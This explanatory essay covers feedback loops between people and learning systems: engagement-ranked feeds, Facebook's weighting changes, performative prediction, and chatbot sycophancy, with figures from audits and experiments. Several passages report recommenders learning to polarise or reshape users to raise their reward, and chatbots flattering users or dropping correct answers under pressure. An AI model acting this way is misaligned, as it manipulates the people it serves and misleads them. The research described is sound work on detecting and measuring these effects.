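# Feedback loops between human behaviour, culture and learning systems, and how they might be deliberately changed

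## How people, culture and learning systems form a loop

Recommender systems and chatbots are learning systems, which means that developers train them on data about what people did, wrote or approved of. A recommender, or ranking system, chooses and orders the items in a feed, such as the posts on X or the videos on TikTok. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions in ordinary language. What people see from these systems influences what they do and write next, and developers train the next version on the new data. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input.

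Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, propose studying this loop as a field of its own. They grant that technology and society have always shaped each other, and that librarians, friends and television advertisements steered people's choices long before computers did. They argue that recommenders have made such advice more widespread, more persuasive and faster, made the whole system more complex, and left a more complete trace. The trace is easy to overlook but may matter most, because a feed can log every pause, whereas a newspaper in 1960 had to rely on sales figures and readers' letters.

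### Where machines enter culture

Culture here means the beliefs, habits, skills and styles that people acquire from one another. Researchers who study cultural evolution think culture changes somewhat as species do, through three processes. Variation means that a population has different traits, such as several ways of cooking rice. Transmission means that people pass traits to one another, by example or by teaching. Selection means that some traits become more common because more people adopt them. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that machines now take part in all three.

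Their example of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. One of its moves was so strange that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. The program had first imitated human games and then played against itself, which took it outside human tradition. The quality of professional human play, as scored by a strong Go program, had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly. Copying AlphaGo explains only part of the rise, because players also began to develop moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier professionals.

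Chatbots help transmit culture. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theorem learns something other people wrote down, through a model trained on their text. But language models work poorly for languages and communities with little training text, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn that using a chatbot to polish such a community's writing could erode part of its culture.

Recommenders change what spreads by selecting among existing accounts and ideas. For example, X's "who to follow" suggestions disproportionately benefited the accounts that were already the most popular.

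The Go case is the best supported of these, because a program can score moves as better or worse. Nobody has a comparable measure for turns of phrase or political opinions, and Brinkmann and colleagues call their longer list of possible effects "tentative conjectures".

### How the systems learn

A ranking system uses engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. For each candidate post, it estimates how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. The estimate depends largely on other people's behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on feeds and personal authenticity, explains that the system in effect looks up how similar users reacted to similar posts. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. X says it scores posts in its For You feed this way. For one release of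 the code, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen reactions, including replies, reposts and time spent on a post, with blocks, mutes and reports as negative signals.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A provocative one has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The provocative post ranks higher, even though it is half as likely to get a like. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely sets the system's objective, the quantity it is designed to increase. *Recommended Selves* notes, however, that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

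Training consists of many small corrections. The platform logs what it showed and what the user did. When the model's prediction was wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the prediction would have been closer to what the user did.

Chatbots learn in two main stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of human text and is corrected after each error, so it learns to imitate human writing fluently. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who offers several solutions and the raters to teachers who pick the best, while Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest analysing the process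 as cultural selection acting on the AI. Developers have since added other stages, such as practice on mathematics and code that a program can check, but human approval still has a strong influence on the manner of the answers.

### Once round each loop

When a user replies angrily to a post about parking fees, the platform logs the reply. After the next round of training, the model scores similar posts a little higher for this user and for people with similar histories. More of them see such posts, some reply, and the platform logs those replies too. People who write posts also affect what the system shows. They notice which posts spread and write more like them, which changes the pool the system picks from even if nobody retrains the model.

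The chatbot's loop usually takes longer. Someone asks for help with a wedding speech, keeps half of the suggested phrases, reads the speech aloud and posts it online. A few guests start using one of the phrases. Developers gather public web pages for the next model, which then learns from prose that an earlier model partly wrote. If the user also rated the answer, the rating may feed back into training separately, through the approval stage. A much shorter loop runs inside a single conversation. Each message from the user becomes part of the input for the next answer, so the person and the chatbot can influence each other within minutes, without any retraining.

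Hardly anyone has observed a full loop of this kind in the real world. Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that analyse the whole loop, and the data behind them typically record what users chose but not what the system had recommended just before. Outside researchers also do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. Most experiments therefore measure one part of the loop, such as how a feed affects opinion, and researchers infer the rest.

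### Loops before machines

Such loops are much older than computers. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) imagined a rumour in 1932 that a solvent bank was insolvent. Depositors who believed the rumour withdrew their money, the queues alarmed other depositors, and within two days the bank had failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that causes people to act in ways that make it true.

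Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers accepted the work that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists took this as proof. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

A learning system can produce its own evidence in this way. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. They find crime there partly because they are there, and their reports feed the next prediction. After many rounds, the simulated map of crime no longer resembled the historical one.

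In the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect" that works through people's idea of themselves. Experts classify people, the people change in response, and the classification then has to change too. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the mean was 17, the larger number had become part of the standard picture, and therapists were drawing out more. A ranking system also groups people, by similar behaviour, but the parallel is loose. The patients knew the name of their diagnosis and could live up to it or resist it, whereas users never hear of the cluster they are placed in, which has no name.

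In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) point out that the models scholars use to measure a culture now also power agents that act in it. As a result, they argue, more precise measurements of a culture's current state come with worse forecasts of how it will change. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle, though their example of a pollster is more persuasive than the analogy to physics. The pollster finds a new cluster of voters, campaigns write messages for that cluster, and if the messages work, the cluster no longer matches what the pollster measured.

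Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about the goals people give to machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) was thinking of checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He wrote that a machine that acts too fast for anyone to step in is safe only if "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory set to maximise output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped. Wiener stressed that being able to switch a machine off is little use without timely information. Feeds fit this description because clicks come back within seconds, while any change in what neighbours believe about each other may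 take years to show, and no platform logs it.

### Push and gain

Some loops run away and others die down. A small equation shows why:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + s

Here x is how far some behaviour has shifted from where it would otherwise be, and t counts trips round the loop. The push, s, is whatever adds to the shift on every trip regardless of what went before, for instance a ranking rule that always favours short videos. The gain, g, is the share of the existing shift that survives one trip. Start at zero with a push of 1, and only the gain makes a difference:

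| Gain | Shift after 2 trips | After 5 trips | After 20 trips | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | never |

When the gain g is below 1, the shift settles at s/(1 − g). When g is above 1, the shift grows without limit in the equation, but in practice something limits it, even if only the number of hours in a day.

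After two trips the four loops look nearly alike, and after five the loop with a gain of 0.9 has covered only two fifths of its eventual distance. So a short experiment on a slow loop can correctly measure a small effect but give little indication of where the loop ends up.

People can change such a loop by reducing either the push or the gain. With a gain of 0.9, halving the push reduces the final shift from 10 to 5, and so does lowering the gain to 0.8 instead. If the push stops altogether, the shift fades by itself when the gain is below 1. When the gain is above 1, the shift keeps growing, and only changing the gain will help.

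Merton's final example can be read as a change of gain. In the four years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Rumours could still start, but insured depositors no longer had a reason to join a queue outside the bank. The comparison is crude, since the other laws and the state of the economy changed as well. The evidence for recommenders is mostly theoretical so far. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a model by Jiang and colleagues in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrows its users' interests, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slow the narrowing. In the policing simulation, Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes a district less likely to receive officers as crimes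 discovered there enter the data.

### Stable outcomes and good ones

Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" when it alters what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that flag patients likely to return soon after discharge. Staff follow up with those patients and fewer of them come back, which makes a useful forecast look wrong.

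Engineers usually retrain a model that no longer fits its data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting cycle, in which engineers optimise the model, its use shifts the data, and they optimise it again. If retraining stops changing the model, the model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, as a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A coin's chance of heads depends partly on the published forecast. With no forecast, heads comes up 70% of the time. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 70% therefore raises the chance to 74%, and a retrained forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%. Repeated retraining brings both to 75%, where the forecast equals the true chance and further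 retraining changes nothing. (This is the earlier equation for push and gain, with both set at 0.2.)

Yet a forecast of about 83% would have a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. It overstates the odds of heads, which makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A recommender optimised only for accuracy can likewise improve its score by making its users more predictable, whether or not the change is good for anyone. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme toy problem, in which methods that search for a stable point end up with the largest possible error.

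Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for well-behaved measures of error, retraining settles if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data, which is in substance a gain below 1. But their theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is used. People who have spent ten years with a feed may not respond to it as newcomers would, so the theory is a better guide to one product over a few months than to a culture over a generation.

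Researchers disagree about which part of the loop matters most. Some hold that ranking by engagement amplifies certain behaviour. Others hold that chatbots reinforce and narrow what their users believe, in extreme cases to the point of lock-in, where contrary evidence no longer changes a belief. Still others reply that people and their culture account for most of the effect, or that no system could be neutral and what matters is who controls it.

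## The view that engagement ranking amplifies behaviour

Critics of engagement ranking say it amplifies certain behaviour, meaning it makes the behaviour more common than it would be under some stated baseline, usually a feed that shows the newest posts first. A ranked feed could amplify anger, for example, by selecting angry posts, by teaching people that angry posts get noticed, or by changing readers' tastes. Researchers have measured how feeds select posts on real platforms. The evidence on what people learn to post comes from company documents and some studies of users, and the evidence on changes in readers' tastes comes mostly from simulations.

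### Picking what gets clicks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the posts in a feed are angry, and that users click on 6% of the angry posts they see and 3% of the others. Of every 1,000 posts, the 200 angry ones get 12 clicks and the 800 others get 24, so a fifth of the posts get a third of the clicks. If the system then gives each kind of post a share of the feed equal to its share of past clicks, the angry share goes from 20% to 33%, then to 50%, then to 67%, even though users have not become angrier or written more angry posts. The ratio of angry posts to other posts doubles each round, a gain of 2, because the click rate for angry posts is twice as high. The angry share therefore keeps rising towards 100%.

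Engineers can slow the rise with exploration, which means filling some slots at random from all the available posts. They can also cap the share of the feed that one kind of post may take up. If 20% of the available posts are still angry, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure follows clicks | 33% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
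| A fifth of slots at random | 31% | 42% | 51% | 70% |
| Half of slots at random | 27% | 31% | 34% | 37% |
| Cap of 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A little exploration doesn't help much, and enough to help means choosing half of each feed without regard to what the user likes. The cap on angry posts works immediately, but somebody has to decide which posts count as angry, and some of the anger it limits is justified.

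Real ranking systems score posts separately for each user, so they can show angry posts to the people who click on them without waiting three rounds. Real users also get bored, which the example ignores. But a twofold difference in reactions is realistic. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. An earlier study of Twitter by William Brady and colleagues, summarised in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, found that each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%.

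Correlations like these don't prove that ranking is responsible. Someone who follows angry accounts will see and share angry posts however the feed is ordered. Attempts to replicate the link between emotion and engagement have also had mixed results.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that takes account of whom people follow. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet they reported what the author seemed to feel, how the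 tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much tweets in the newest-first feed varied. If anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the newest-first feed, or about 77% for political tweets. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Afterwards, readers thought worse of the other side and slightly better of their own.

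The last row of the table matters most for the argument. People in the audit wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen otherwise, even though Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political content, then, what held their attention was a poor guide to their stated preference, meaning what they say they want when asked. This counts against the defence that people click on what they want, so a feed full of angry posts gives them what they like.

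Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The selected tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in Twitter's ranking. They were also less hostile, almost entirely because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and fewer tweets came from people on that side. Milli and colleagues point out that about half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

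The audit is also limited by its sample, which was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. More importantly, Twitter had already been ranking tweets for years while people chose whom to follow and learned how to write. If ranking had made everyone's tweets angrier in that time, the tweets in the newest-first feed would be angrier too, and comparing the two feeds would not measure that part of the effect.

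In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied values instead of emotions. They collected the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic human values, such as caring and tradition. They then compared these labels with the values each user claimed to hold, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. Among those same posts, the values that the ranking promoted correlated with the users' own at −0.15.

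The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had found a milder result, that an engagement feed's order was unrelated to a ranking by the user's chosen values.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to posts to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore see more posts they disagree with. This part of the study relies on only 961 reactions from 149 people, and the researchers call for an experiment to test the cause.

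Some support came from inside X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke anger. He added that a month earlier X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His admission that the predictor contributed to ragebait is more convincing than his figure for the reduction, which a company has an obvious reason to announce.

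### What people learn to post

Ranking can change what people post as well as the order in which posts appear, because people can see how well their posts did. In 2021 Brady and colleagues reported that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage became more likely to express it later. This could also happen in a newest-first feed, since likes come from other people, but ranking strengthens the effect by changing the size of the audience. If a system shows a post expressing outrage to 10,000 people instead of 1,000, and the same fraction of them like it, its author gets ten times as many likes.

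In 2023 Brady and colleagues proposed a reason why engagement ranking amplifies behaviour so easily. When people learn from others, they pay special attention to prestigious people and members of their own group, and to moral and emotional information, which together the researchers call PRIME. These habits are useful in a small community, where they help people learn from a skilled neighbour and hear quickly about a cheat. A feed that developers train to hold attention will favour such material because people look at it, whether or not anyone at the company intends it. The researchers argue that users then form a wrong picture of one another. For instance, somebody who mostly sees the other side's angriest members may take them for typical.

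The Twitter audit supports the emotional part of this theory better than the part about groups. If favouring one's own side were only a reflex that ranking exploits, it should weaken when people reflect and say what they want. But in the audit, ranking by stated preference gave readers a larger share of posts from their own political side.

In *The better algorithms of our nature*, Stafford describes research that found more anger on Twitter in 2025 than in 2013, among both politicians and citizens. The researchers also found an increase when they followed the same people over time, so calmer users leaving the platform cannot fully explain it. Ranking may have contributed, but so may political changes over those twelve years.

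### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The fullest record of people adapting to a ranking rule comes from Facebook. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing of videos and articles. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and predicted that the change would reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal company documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

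Facebook called its new objective "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A significant comment, a message or a more substantial reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted as much as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021).

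KVIA, an American broadcaster, reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust its ranking weights. The respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about whether they commented or shared. Facebook's researchers later found much the same pattern in the results. Users found posts from close friends and relatives more trustworthy and more meaningful, but the harm from the extra weight on comments and reshares was greater than this benefit.

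In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or fighting with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multiplier. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

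Peretti had a commercial interest in how Facebook ranked posts, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers heard similar accounts from political parties. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Some European parties said they had changed not just their tone but their policy positions to do better on the platform.

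The change worked by the company's commercial measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day, while time spent went down, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Company data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, they also found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation and toxic material.

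Staff traced part of the problem to one component of the formula, which raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on fixes, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for "meaningful social interactions", the formula's objective. Facebook did lower some of the weights. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares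 less influence over the ranking of political posts.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting objectionable content and that people will exploit any optimisation, so the company had a team to deal with it.

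Stone's answer is right, but it rebuts a broader claim than the one the documents support, which is that a change in ranking weights led publishers and parties to post differently. Even this narrower claim calls for caution, because a party that has turned nasty would rather blame Facebook than itself, and nobody could separate the effect of the new weights from everything else happening in politics. In Spain, a security firm found that insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. The 2020 tests on civic and health content are better evidence, since staff altered one component of the ranking and false content became less common. The parties' accounts are still hard to dismiss, because they agree closely across countries and several parties described doing something they would have preferred not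 to do.

### Changing the reader

The simplest version of this view doesn't require readers' tastes to change, though they may. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, who chose items partly by taste and partly by how high a recommender had placed them. A user might therefore click an item because they like it or merely because it was near the top. Developers who train the next version on such clicks cannot easily tell which, a problem the researchers call algorithmic confounding.

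When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then less alike again. When they retrained it every round for 90 rounds, choices became more alike than they would have been under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes. This fall in the differences between people, called homogenisation, brought no corresponding benefit. The users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. In an early trial, giving some clicks less weight in training, to correct for the recommender's influence, could make choices both more varied and more useful.

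In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate users whose tastes change. A user's interest in an item rises a little after a click and falls a little when the user sees the item and doesn't click. If each step for an item is 0.01, a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so interest grows by 0.0046 on average each time the item appears. A user at −1 clicks 27% of the time and loses interest at the same rate. Only at exactly 0 is interest equally likely to rise or fall, and chance soon moves it away from 0. Jiang and colleagues call such a loop degenerate, meaning that interest ends up arbitrarily far from where it started.

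They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the item keeps appearing forever. The recommender affects only the speed. The fastest of the five they tested always chose the items that reinforced interest most strongly, and the slowest chose at random, but even random choice eventually led to degeneration. Exploration, which curbed the feedback in the click example, can have the opposite effect in this model, because trying out more items helps the system find the most habit-forming ones. Limiting how often any item appears prevents degeneration, provided the supply of new items grows at least as fast as users consume them.

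These results come from a model in which users never tire of anything. Jiang and colleagues say that designers usually don't know how real users' interests develop. They chose rules that make interests ever more extreme to see what a recommender could do about it.

The most worrying possibility is that a system could score better by changing its users. A ranking system trained only to get the next click gains nothing from this. But some companies have begun to train recommenders for long-run engagement by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and moves towards those that bring the most reward over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. Now suppose that ten right-wing articles would annoy this user enough to raise the click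 rate on left-wing articles to 60%. Showing those ten first would bring 1 click, and the twenty left-wing articles after them would bring 12, so annoying the user would bring 13 clicks instead of 12.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a standard learning program learns this kind of strategy. It chose thirty articles in a row for simulated users, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter to learn what they liked. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the equivalent with right-wing users, but not with the centrist. No part of the program represented "polarise the user" as a goal. But Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the simulation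 so that opposing articles polarise people, based on some studies of social media. They showed that such a program will exploit a weakness of this kind if users have it, but not how strongly real users have it.

Forbidding a recommender to plan ahead may not stop it from changing its users' interests. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated 20 copies of a news recommender side by side, each trained only to predict the current click. Every ten steps, they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted further, and the audience often shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. No copy planned ahead, but those whose users happened to become easier to predict scored better, so the selection kept them. Moving copies between groups of users,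 so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused, largely removed the problem in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Platforms do something loosely similar when they try several versions of a feed on different users and keep the one with the best retention. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this process has ever selected a feed because it changed its users.

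In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose checking for such effects before a company launches a recommender. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then use it to forecast how preferences would change under the new system and under random recommendations, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. In their simulation, a recommender that planned ahead drove nearly everyone's preferences to the same point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less. A third, penalised for moving preferences away from the forecast under random recommendations, avoided most of this effect and still kept users engaged. Random recommendations are a debatable comparison, since people's preferences also change for good reasons.

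Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. Experiments on real users have since tested effects on political attitudes. One on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on people's dislike of the other party, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. A change in opinion doesn't show whether the system scored better because of it. Finding out would require a platform's records of what it recommended, what people did next, and how well the system could predict their behaviour before and after.

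## The view that chatbots reinforce and narrow belief

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, it can agree with a view that nobody else holds. Critics worry that a person may become surer of a mistake because a chatbot keeps endorsing it. They also worry that a whole population may drift towards the same beliefs, because millions of people consult the same few models and developers train the next models on what those people write. Experiments with users support part of the first worry, while the case for the second rests mostly on mathematical models and simulations.

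### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can come from the stage of training in which people compare answers. Nobody could rate every answer a chatbot gives, so developers train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which of two answers people would choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the preference model. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the preference model will score such answers higher, and the adjustment will make the chatbot more likely to give them.

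In 2023 it was easy to show that chatbots were sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when users said they liked it and less when users said they disliked it. When the researchers answered correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the right poet when asked.

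To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, along with the rater's choice in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

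Even a six-point advantage for agreeing answers can compound during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot agrees with mistaken users half the time and that raters choose the agreeing answer in 56% of comparisons. If each round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by 56/44, the chatbot agrees 92% of the time after ten rounds. The example leaves out the reward for truthfulness, which discourages agreement with mistaken users. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to select answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased as the selection became stronger.

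Newer evidence suggests that approval is only part of the cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, ranging from those trained only to predict text to finished products. The text predictors rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. Most of these gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user named an alternative. Later training usually begins with imitating example answers, before raters' approval is used, so the habit may start there.

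These tests count how often a model gives in to the user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy had not examined how people perceive it, although flattery involves a listener as well as a speaker. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be sycophantic, or it may be giving reasonable weight to someone who could know better.

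### What agreement does to the user

Personal advice is a harder case than poetry because no reference book contains the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study social sycophancy, in which a chatbot approves of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. Across the 11 models they tested, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

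The Decoder describes one of the milder cases, in which somebody had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, replied that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One also varied the warmth of the reply, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point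 scale differed between participants who got approval and those who got disapproval.

| Approval compared with disapproval | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

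Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. A warm tone made no difference to these judgments. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain this effect.

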